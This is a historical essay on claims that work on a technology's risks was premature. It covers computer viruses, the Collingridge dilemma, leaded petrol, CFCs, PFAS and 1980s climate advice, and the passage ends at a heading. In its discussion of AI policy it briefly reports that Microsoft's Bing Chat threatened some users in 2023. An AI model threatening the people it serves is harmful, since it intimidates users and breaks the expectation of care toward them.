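# The Track Record of Claims That a Technology's Risks Were Premature to Address

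## What it means to call work on a risk premature

A claim of prematurity is a recorded statement that it is too early to study, prepare for or regulate a named risk. In 1987 the computer scientist Fred Cohen asked the US National Science Foundation, a federal funder of academic research, to pay for work on defences against computer viruses. The agency declined because the subject "wasn't of current interest", Cohen later told Lemos (2003) in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*. The first worm to spread widely across the internet appeared in November 1988.

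Claims of this kind usually answer an early warning, which is a reasoned public or internal statement that a technology may do harm, made before people generally accept the harm. Cohen (1987) published such a warning the same year, describing several experiments and some defensive schemes. Other fields have produced very similar replies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three of them with the subject blanked out and invite the reader to guess who was speaking: a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and a group of US representatives opposing a California AI bill in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this is weak evidence that such claims are wrong, because someone who correctly doubted a false alarm (a warning about a danger that later evidence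 shows was absent or far smaller than people feared) would have used the same words.

### Research, preparation and binding rules

A person who says "too early" may be objecting to research on a risk, to preparation for it, or to binding rules about it. Research means finding out whether the danger is real and how it works. Preparation is anything that makes a later response faster or cheaper without restricting anyone yet, such as monitoring, incident reporting or a design that leaves room for a fix. Binding rules require people to change what they do.

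Responses to a risk differ greatly in how disruptive they are and how easily they can be reversed. A funder can stop a grant next year, while a ban may close factories, so evidence far too weak to justify a ban can still justify a grant. Someone in 1987 could have been right that a law on computer virus protection was premature and still been wrong to refuse research funding.

People on record often distinguish between rules and research themselves. Singer thought the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" but also wrote that it needed more observation, so he objected to rules while supporting research. The doctor in 1965 went further and wanted no action at all without reasonably positive evidence. In the AI debate, Casper and colleagues discuss a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argue for a high standard of evidence before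 any "highly committal" policy. The article also calls for monitoring, incident reporting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), so counting it as a claim that all work on AI risk is premature would be a mistake.

There is a good practical case for waiting to make rules. Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, notes that lawsuits usually need evidence of harm to succeed, and that legislators often want such evidence before they act. A society that reacts to evidence wastes less on trivial worries, though Andrews also finds this approach morally and intellectually unsatisfying.

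The line between research and rules blurs when a rule exists to produce evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that if regulators wait for evidence before requiring disclosure, the evidence may never appear. That seems right for disclosure rules, but it is a much weaker argument for a ban or a licensing scheme, which can itself do a lot of harm if it is a mistake.

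### The reasons people give

Eight reasons come up again and again:

- Nobody has proved any harm.
- Better evidence is coming.
- The danger is far off.
- Engineers can add protection later.
- The attack is not practical.
- Rules would stifle the field.
- The industry is too young.
- Nobody can do anything useful yet.

Most claims that work on a risk is premature contain a forecast. "Better evidence is coming" fails if the harm comes before the evidence does. "Engineers can add protection later" fails if it costs too much to retrofit a system that is already built and in wide use. "Rules would stifle the field" can be true even when the danger is real.

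The claim that nobody has proved any harm depends on what counts as proof. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a wider standard that counts technically grounded predictions and comparisons with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. If only observed harm counts, there can be no evidence of an unprecedented danger until it has caused harm. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that forecasts of such dangers have no past data to calibrate against, and a wider standard does let in bad forecasts along with good ones.

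A claim of prematurity is much easier to check when the person making it names in advance an observable event or measurement that would end the waiting. Without such a trigger, the claim can be repeated indefinitely. The "if-then" safety commitments in AI are an attempt to set triggers by tying a developer's precautions to thresholds of dangerous capability. Bommasani's article instead offers four milestones, the first of which is a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues complain that nobody could tell when such a milestone had been met, and point out that a public database with a taxonomy of AI risks already existed before the article came out.

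The reason people give for not acting on a risk may also differ from the actual cause of the delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies of environmental and health hazards, lists several causes of delay. Some issues were new and difficult, and officials evaluated information badly or inconsistently. Companies and leading scientists of the day opposed action, and institutions favoured the status quo and the short term. A company with money at stake can still be correct that a danger is small, so its motive is a reason to check its claim more carefully but doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

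### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this rarely happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

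The book's example is the car, which Croy (1996) describes in detail in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or what driving would do to social life. By the time everyone could see those effects, change had become difficult. Part of the reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, emphasises a political reason, which is that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge also thought that scale made mistakes harder to undo, and studied nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle as cases of big, capital-heavy projects that are slow to change when problems appear.

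People who say "too early" can cite the first half of the dilemma, and their critics can cite the second. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a version from the ethics of technology, in which ethicists come in either too soon, when their work is too speculative to rely on, or too late to shape anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, whose capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks comes in slowly. They add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, which the story of the car leaves out. Ineffective rules can then become as hard to remove as a harmful technology.

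*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless. Collingridge proposed giving up on prediction and making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. When nobody knows what a correction will cost, Collingridge recommended the option with low fixed costs. Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course than a few huge ones, though the buyer gives up some economies of scale. This is a form of preparation, and Collingridge thought it made sense even when it is too early to know what the harm will be.

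The main objection is that ignorance comes in degrees. Croy compares the car in 1908 with the electric car in 1990. Both were new in some sense, but people could forecast the electric car's effects far better. Most technologies fall somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing too late, and Croy thinks the way out of the dilemma lies in that middle ground. Croy also objects to Collingridge's remedy, flexibility. Flexibility costs money, and a planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Deciding how much flexibility to buy therefore requires some of the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's more modest advice is to make sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

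Experience since 1980 mostly supports the objection. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel, giving off known pollutants or leaving known wastes. Regulators can deal with these even if the machine is unfamiliar. Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years involved harms of this kind. The slow and bitter fights came when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in animals' bodies. So a new mechanism of harm predicts regulatory trouble better than a new technology does. Andrews similarly distinguishes unintended harms from unexpected ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller does not intend to make the patient drowsy, but expects it and warns against driving.

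The European Environment Agency concludes from nine histories, including those of leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and second-hand tobacco smoke, that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. That counts against the idea that ignorance of a technology's risks is unavoidable early on. It does not show how often risks are known early, since most of the agency's cases are ones where a warning existed and no one acted on it.

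A more basic difficulty in using the dilemma to judge a particular claim is that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. We can tell whether 1987 was early for computer viruses only from their history.

### Scoring a claim

A claim of prematurity can get one of four scores:

- Right: the danger did not appear, or waiting lost nothing that early work would have saved.
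- Wrong: the danger appeared, and waiting added avoidable harm or cost.
- Partly right: the claim was right on one point, such as the date, and wrong on another.
- Unresolved: the evidence does not yet settle the matter.

The score applies to whatever the claim opposed, so one statement can be right that rules were premature and wrong that research was. It does not measure the speaker's intelligence, because a sensible person with poor evidence can be wrong and a careless one can be right by luck.

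A claim that work on a risk is premature can be right even if the danger later arrives. The 1988 worm came after the 1987 refusal, but showing that the refusal was wrong also requires evidence that the research would have reduced the damage. A missed warning, or false negative, is a sound warning that people did not act on in time.

Whether waiting left people exposed to a harm depends on how long protection takes to put in place and on the lead time, the years between a warning and when the harm arrives or becomes undeniable. The danger being far off is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Suppose the harm is twenty years away. If protection takes five years, people can wait ten and still have it in place in time. If it takes fifteen, the same ten-year wait leaves them exposed for five years.

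### Hindsight and prevention

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. It does the most damage when someone estimates how much early work would have helped. Everybody now knows which defence mattered, but researchers at the time would not have, and they would have spent some of the money on ideas that failed. The imagined early programme is therefore nearly always better targeted than a real one would have been, which makes waiting look more harmful than it was.

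Sutcliffe (2014), in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, asks how to tell a crank from a person with an early warning. This looks easy in hindsight because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others that officials heard in the same year.

When nothing bad happens, people can also wrongly conclude that the risk was small. Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A disaster with a one per cent chance of happening each year has about a 74 per cent chance of not happening in thirty years. A good record over a few decades is therefore weak evidence against a rare danger, though it is decent evidence against a frequent one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* applies this reasoning even to the fear that particle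 colliders might destroy the Earth, arguing that the safe outcome of the experiments could still have been luck.

Prevention creates a harder problem, because prevented harm looks like a false alarm. The projected number of radiation deaths among the public from the 2011 Fukushima reactor failures rounds to zero. The same article attributes this to the aggressive evacuation of nearby communities, which led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Someone who saw only the radiation figure might conclude that the evacuation was pointless.

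A claim of prematurity can look right because people ignored it, built the protection and then saw no harm. Settling the matter takes evidence that doesn't depend on that outcome, such as harm in places that had no protection, near misses, or a mechanism that scientists have measured directly. If this evidence shows with high confidence that the suspected risk never existed, the claim was right, and any official measure against the risk was a regulatory false positive. If it shows that the danger was real and that waiting would have led to harm, the claim was wrong even though nobody got hurt. Without such evidence, the score stays unresolved.

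## Waiting for proof of harm from leaded petrol and CFCs

In practice, the claim that nobody has proved any harm leaves critics to produce the proof, and sales continue until they do. How long that takes depends on who holds the data and what people agree to count as proof. The history of leaded petrol shows this in unusual detail because the main parties met in Washington in 1925 and the government published what they said.

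### The first warnings about lead

In 1921 researchers at General Motors under Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stops an engine from knocking even at one part in 1,300 of the fuel. Knock is the sound of fuel burning far too fast in the cylinder. Without knock, engineers could compress the fuel and air harder and get more work from each gallon.

Doctors already knew that lead was a cumulative poison. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through letters of the time. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The director suggested relying on industry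 for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about the danger, Midgley answered that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By the summer of 1924 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, set up to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Bureau staff kept the word "lead" out of their internal letters, in case a newspaper got hold of one.

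In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 fell seriously ill within five days. The victims had tremors and hallucinations. Workers at a DuPont plant called their workplace "the House of the Butterflies" because so many colleagues snatched at insects that weren't there. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released a preliminary report that found no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard professor of public health, called the report "inadequate", and critics complained that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

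The deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, but very little about the danger of exhaust fumes, which contained far less lead. The industry based its defence on that difference.

### The 1925 conference and the Kehoe rule

Several people had written to the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, early that winter asking for a conference. In May 1925, Cumming told the conference delegates that a winter conference would have been "somewhat premature" because nobody had finished investigating (United States Public Health Service, 1925). He also said that no federal law gave the Public Health Service power over the trade in tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful.

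Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave the most detailed warning. Henderson and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets. They knew roughly how much lead and carbon monoxide a car would emit, so they could estimate that a person on a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. Henderson admitted that this figure was high because it assumed all the lead left the exhaust pipe. Henderson also cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning, and added that garage workers would take in much more lead than people on the street.

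Henderson also argued that not one good physician in a thousand would recognise a mild case, so a lack of reported cases was weak evidence of safety. Rosner and Markowitz quote a further prediction that conditions "would grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the industry, promised in reply that if anyone showed an actual hazard, distribution would stop "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that facts rather than fears should guide the decision.

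The historian Alan Loeb later named this position the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the rule suited Ethyl whether or not lead in petrol was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, the public would carry the risk during the long wait for proof, and nobody could enforce the promise.

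Kehoe did have some data. In one experiment, he put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated for comparison, but both groups had about the same amount of lead in their bodies. Dust from returned cans of the additive, stored in the same room, had contaminated all of them. Kehoe considered the experiment spoiled and said that ordinary handling of petrol could never produce such conditions, but Henderson thought it fairly illustrated what happens when people leave lead lying around.

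Ethyl had stopped sales two weeks before the conference. Two health officials proposed keeping the product off the market until a committee had reported. A Pennsylvania official objected that there would be no clinical data if nobody made or sold it. This is a real difficulty with demanding proof of safety in advance, but Henderson pointed out that a halt to general sales would still allow a large experiment in garages.

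The Surgeon General's committee had about seven months, in which it examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol for about two years. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause slow, less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. This was defensible given the evidence the committee had, because it combined permission to sell with a plan to study the effects of longer exposure.

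### Forty years of industry data

Nobody carried out the plan. Kehoe advised that the industry should pay for further studies, and the Public Health Service agreed. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next forty years. Needleman was a leading figure in the later fight against lead, so the chapter is a partisan's account. But Kehoe said much the same in 1966, when he told the Senate that most research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory, funded by the additive's makers and distributors.

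Kehoe's human studies had the same problem as the guinea pig studies. He first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same factory, and found lead in both groups. He then looked for people with no exposure in a farming village outside Mexico City, and found lead there too. Kehoe concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. He also thought that young children did not get lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl). He counted only recognisable illness as poisoning, so a child who had become a little slower at school did not count as evidence.

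Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had been measuring tiny amounts of lead in minerals to work out the age of the Earth, and had to take extraordinary care to keep stray lead out of the samples. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors. City air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as he estimated for preindustrial air. He argued that "normal" lead levels were only typical, and that the groups Kehoe had treated as unexposed had been exposed like everyone else.

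The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. Representatives of Ethyl visited Patterson, who said they tried to buy him out with research money. Afterwards the Public Health Service didn't renew Patterson's longstanding research contract, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another. Needleman and Gee treat the loss of these contracts as retaliation, which seems likely, though the sequence of events alone can't prove it.

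Some governments still demanded strong proof of harm long afterwards. In the 1980s British ministers asked a scientific panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm". In a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, Erik Millstone points out that the ministers would have got a rather different answer if they had asked for the lowest dose at which any harmful effect appears.

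### The phase-down and the damage

The car industry finally moved away from leaded petrol because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new cars would have converters to meet the Clean Air Act. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol, on health grounds. It estimated that this would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement put the figure at a million. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rules, holding that regulation under the Act should come before the harm and, if possible, prevent it.

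The cuts then provided much of the missing proof. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The average child's blood lead was 13.7 µg/dl in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and household paint, so petrol doesn't explain the whole decline. But the Kehoe rule had made this evidence almost impossible to get, because while everyone breathed the exhaust there was nobody to compare them with.

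Researchers could now study children with little lead in their blood, and found harm at lower and lower levels. An increase in blood lead from below 1 to 10 µg/dl is associated with a loss of about six IQ points, more than the loss from a further increase to 20. US health authorities lowered their level of concern for children from 60 µg/dl in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s, and now use 3.5. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* notes that this figure only identifies the most exposed 2.5 per cent of young children and does not mark a safe dose. In a survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 µg/dl. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the preindustrial level at about 0.016. If that is right, the average child in 1976 had more than 800 times the natural amount, and Patterson's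 figure was too low.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, combined census data, blood-lead measurements and records of leaded petrol use to estimate how much lead Americans of each age had taken in as small children, and how much IQ they had lost as a result. They estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead above 5 µg/dl in early childhood, and that the total loss was about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. The estimate is indirect, especially for people who were children before national blood surveys began, and it includes lead from paint and other sources. Even if the total is off by a good deal, the harm was still very large.

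The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. In August 2021, after Algeria stopped selling it, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) declared the end of leaded petrol for cars worldwide (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021). UNEP credits the phase-out with preventing 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saving 2.44 trillion dollars. According to ScienceAlert, the dollar figure comes from a 2010 study, so it is better read as a rough indication.

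The claim that it was too early to restrict leaded petrol was wrong, because the danger was real and Americans burned over six million tons of lead in the roughly fifty years between Clark's letter and the first federal cuts. There were also alternatives. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the mixture, though he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Refusing to pay for public research was the worse mistake, because research would have cost little and restricted nobody. The research might still have taken decades to settle the question, since Patterson's methods didn't exist in 1926.

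### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. These gases are not flammable or poisonous, and they replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were dangerous when they leaked. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol cans and foams, and as solvents.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and don't wash out in rain, so they drift up into the stratosphere over many years. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

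- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else captures it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a thinner ozone layer means more of both.

The producers argued that the theory was untested and that rules should wait for measurements. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health, which is almost exactly what Kehoe had promised in 1925. In 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the theory was probably right and advised that regulation could wait for better data, but for no more than about two years. That deadline was a big improvement on an open-ended demand for proof. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol cans.

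The case for waiting then got stronger for a while. CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents continued to grow, but the National Academy's forecast of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Someone following the official forecasts could reasonably have thought the alarm had been exaggerated.

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third or more. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which release chlorine in a very reactive form when sunlight returns after the polar winter. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century without proof that CFCs had caused the hole. Aircraft measurements made that same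 month tied the hole firmly to chlorine, but the results were not yet out when governments signed. In 1988, after a scientific panel had reviewed the evidence, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest.

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP estimated in their 2022 assessment that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UNEP estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those two figures depend on a model of the world without that action, though researchers have measured the underlying chemistry directly.

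The industry's claim that rules were premature was also wrong. The main CFCs stay in the air for roughly fifty to a hundred years, so much of what factories released while governments waited is still there. Waiting did far less damage than it did with lead, partly because the aerosol ban had already ended one large use.

### Why action on CFCs came sooner

Governments took 13 years to go from the first paper on CFCs to a treaty. Regulators had only a few CFC manufacturers to deal with, but that alone probably does not explain the pace, because tetraethyl lead also had very few manufacturers, and they fought regulation hard. DuPont, which made both products, sued to block the lead rules in the 1970s but came to support international limits on CFCs in 1986.

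The main difference was probably whether the companies had something else to sell. Aerosol makers could switch to pumps or other propellants almost at once, and the big chemical firms were well placed to make replacement refrigerants, but Ethyl's business was the additive itself. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend 100 million dollars on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. His account relies on his memory of an evening with plenty of wine, but it fits DuPont's behaviour. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, had given the 1925 conference a more encouraging example. British chemists found a substitute for a toxic aircraft varnish during the First World War, after twelve workers had died and members of Parliament had asked about every death.

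Control of the data also mattered. University chemists and government laboratories did much of the important work on ozone, and they didn't need a company's approval to publish. The ozone hole was also striking and easy to understand on a map. The harm from lead was harder to see because it was spread across a whole population, and parents couldn't tell that a child had lost two or three IQ points.

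The treaty's design also helped. The first cuts were modest, and members could tighten them as the science improved. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money for the switch, while limits on trade with non-members discouraged countries from staying out. A 1978 European directive on leaded petrol was much less flexible. It prevented member states from requiring less than 0.15 grams of lead per litre, so Britain had to get the law changed in 1985 before it could require new cars to run on lead-free fuel.

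### The case for demanding proof

Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because the warnings about them were right, so a reader who knows only these two histories may conclude that demanding proof is always a stalling tactic. Many suspected harms turn out to be small or absent, as happened with the sweetener saccharin. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that its first collection of cases also left out such false positives, and it added a study of them to the second.

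J. F. Cole, a defender of the lead industry whom Nriagu quotes, objected in 1975 that nobody can ever be certain that a substance has no ill effects, recognised or unrecognised. If society banned everything that might have an unknown effect, it would lose many useful things. Cole was wrong about lead, but his general argument is sound, and it means that demanding absolute proof of safety is as unreasonable as demanding absolute proof of harm.

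Substitutes carry risks of their own. In 1919 a London bus company successfully tested a blend of alcohol and benzene as an alternative to petrol, and scientists later found that benzene causes cancer. When American refiners removed lead from petrol, some added the compound MTBE, which leaked into groundwater. CFCs were themselves introduced as a safe replacement for earlier refrigerants, and the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced them are powerful greenhouse gases. A regulator who bans a product on thin evidence may push its users towards a substitute that nobody has studied.

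These are good reasons to want evidence before a ban, but they don't justify letting the seller control the research or expanding sales to a whole country while it goes on. The large garage experiment that Henderson was willing to allow could have produced evidence while general sales stayed on hold.

### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that many of them last in the environment more or less indefinitely.

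The two main American producers, 3M and DuPont, knew of worrying results long before the public did. DuPont's toxicologists saw enlarged livers in test animals in the early 1960s, and 3M found the chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay over 10 million dollars in penalties to settle EPA charges that it had failed to report what it knew about one of them, PFOA. Later research on about 69,000 people living near a DuPont plant found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The demand for proof again favoured companies that already had data they had not disclosed.

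PFAS regulation in 2026 is uneven. In 2024 the EPA set drinking-water limits of four parts per trillion for PFOA and its relative PFOS. It has since decided to keep those limits, but has moved to give water suppliers until 2031 to comply and to withdraw limits on several other PFAS. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026. The European Union is still considering a 2023 proposal from five countries to restrict nearly all PFAS.

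The argument is now about whether regulators need separate proof of harm for each PFAS chemical. Industry groups say the family is too varied for a single rule, and some members are indeed much less mobile and less toxic than others. But with thousands of chemicals, separate proof could take longer than it did for lead, and producers can replace a restricted chemical with a close relative. DuPont replaced PFOA with a compound known as GenX, which then turned up in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina. The claim that restrictions were premature was wrong for PFOA and PFOS, but it remains unresolved for the family as a whole.

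## Waiting for better evidence on climate change

The people who advised governments around 1980 to wait on climate change mostly accepted that burning coal, oil and gas would warm the Earth, whereas Robert Kehoe and the makers of leaded petrol had argued that nobody had shown any harm. The climate advisers expected scientists to find out fairly soon how much and how fast the Earth would warm, and thought governments would decide better once they knew. More than four decades of research are now available to check their forecast of how quickly scientists would find out.

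### What scientists knew in 1979

Carbon dioxide (CO₂) lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers reported that fossil fuels were adding CO₂ to the air, but they could not predict how much the Earth would warm. Rahmstorf (2015) recounts that they wanted better models and more powerful computers first. Waiting worked in that case, because scientists had the models by July 1979. That month nine of them met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge how far to trust the results.

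Charney's group estimated that doubling the CO₂ in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. Scientists call this warming the climate sensitivity. The group looked for a neglected effect that might cancel the warming and found none, but thought the oceans could delay it by several decades.

Verner Suomi chaired the board that received the National Research Council's report *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), and warned in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." His concern was that the oceans take up heat slowly, so measured temperatures at any moment reflect only part of the warming that past emissions will cause. A government that waits until it can measure serious warming will face more warming from emissions already released.

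The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) had already stated that switching to other energy sources "would require many decades" and that learning to make reliable climate estimates could take decades too. If each took thirty years, doing one after the other would take sixty years instead of the thirty needed to do both at once. The 1977 panel did not draw that conclusion and asked mainly for urgent research.

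### Who called action premature

The question became political in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted to use more American coal to ease the energy crisis. In July 1979 Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald objected that this would release more CO₂ than the existing mix of fuels, and wanted the government to understand the consequences before it paid for the programme. So uncertainty about the climate could also be a reason to hold back a new source of emissions.

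MacDonald was also the lead author of a 1979 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. Its authors predicted 2 to 3°C of warming from doubled CO₂, but concluded that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" to limit it. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, quote several similar statements from the next three years:

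- In spring 1980 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the economist Thomas Schelling wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."
- In April 1980 Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, called it a disservice to alarm the public about hazards "so speculative and uncertain".
- Scientists who met in Villach, Austria, in late 1980 thought it "premature to develop a management plan to control CO2 levels".
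- In March 1982 members of the Academy's Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee agreed "that talk about mitigation is premature".

Schelling's panel stated the claim most clearly, because it compared how fast people could learn about the problem with how fast the problem would develop. But none of these statements gives a date or a measurement that would end the waiting, whereas the Academy's committee on CFCs had set a limit of about two years.

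### The two reports of October 1983

Congress had asked the Academy for a full study of CO₂ in the 1980 law that created the synthetic fuels programme. A committee chaired by William Nierenberg, a physicist who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, produced the study, *Changing Climate*, which came out in October 1983. Two days earlier, the EPA had released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes.

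| | EPA | Academy |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ doubles | by 2060 | around 2070 |
| Warming | about 2°C by 2040 and over 5°C by 2100 | 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled CO₂, probably in the lower part of that range |
| Sea-level rise | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | about 70 cm in 100 years |
| Advice | study energy options, prepare to adapt, do more research | do more research, keep energy policy as it is for now |

Seidel later told Gizmodo that the underlying science of the two reports was "probably 98 per cent identical", but Nierenberg and colleagues call the reports' scientific conclusions "very different". The CO₂ forecasts were fairly close, but the EPA expected much more warming and allowed for far greater sea level rise.

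George Keyworth, President Ronald Reagan's science adviser, called the EPA report "unwarranted and unnecessarily alarmist" and endorsed the Academy's. Yet the EPA had not asked for drastic action either. Seidel and Keyes found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would do much to limit warming, lowering the projected rise by 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C, and they thought such a ban was politically and economically impossible. But they argued that a shift away from fossil fuels could happen "more gradually and therefore less expensively" if it began early. In its editorial *Polar alarum* that month, The Christian Science Monitor regretted that people had dismissed the EPA report, because the EPA had at least considered how energy policy might have to change. The newspaper said the Academy had avoided that question by holding that nothing would be lost by waiting.

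The White House was also undermining the research it told people to wait for. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the endnotes to a history of climate denial, quote Charles Keeling, who had measured CO₂ in the air since 1958. After Reagan took office, the Department of Energy cut its spending on CO₂ research and told Keeling to expect no more money from it after 1982. Nierenberg had long supported Keeling's work and the committee wanted more research, so the administration was responsible for this failure.

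### How to read the Academy's report

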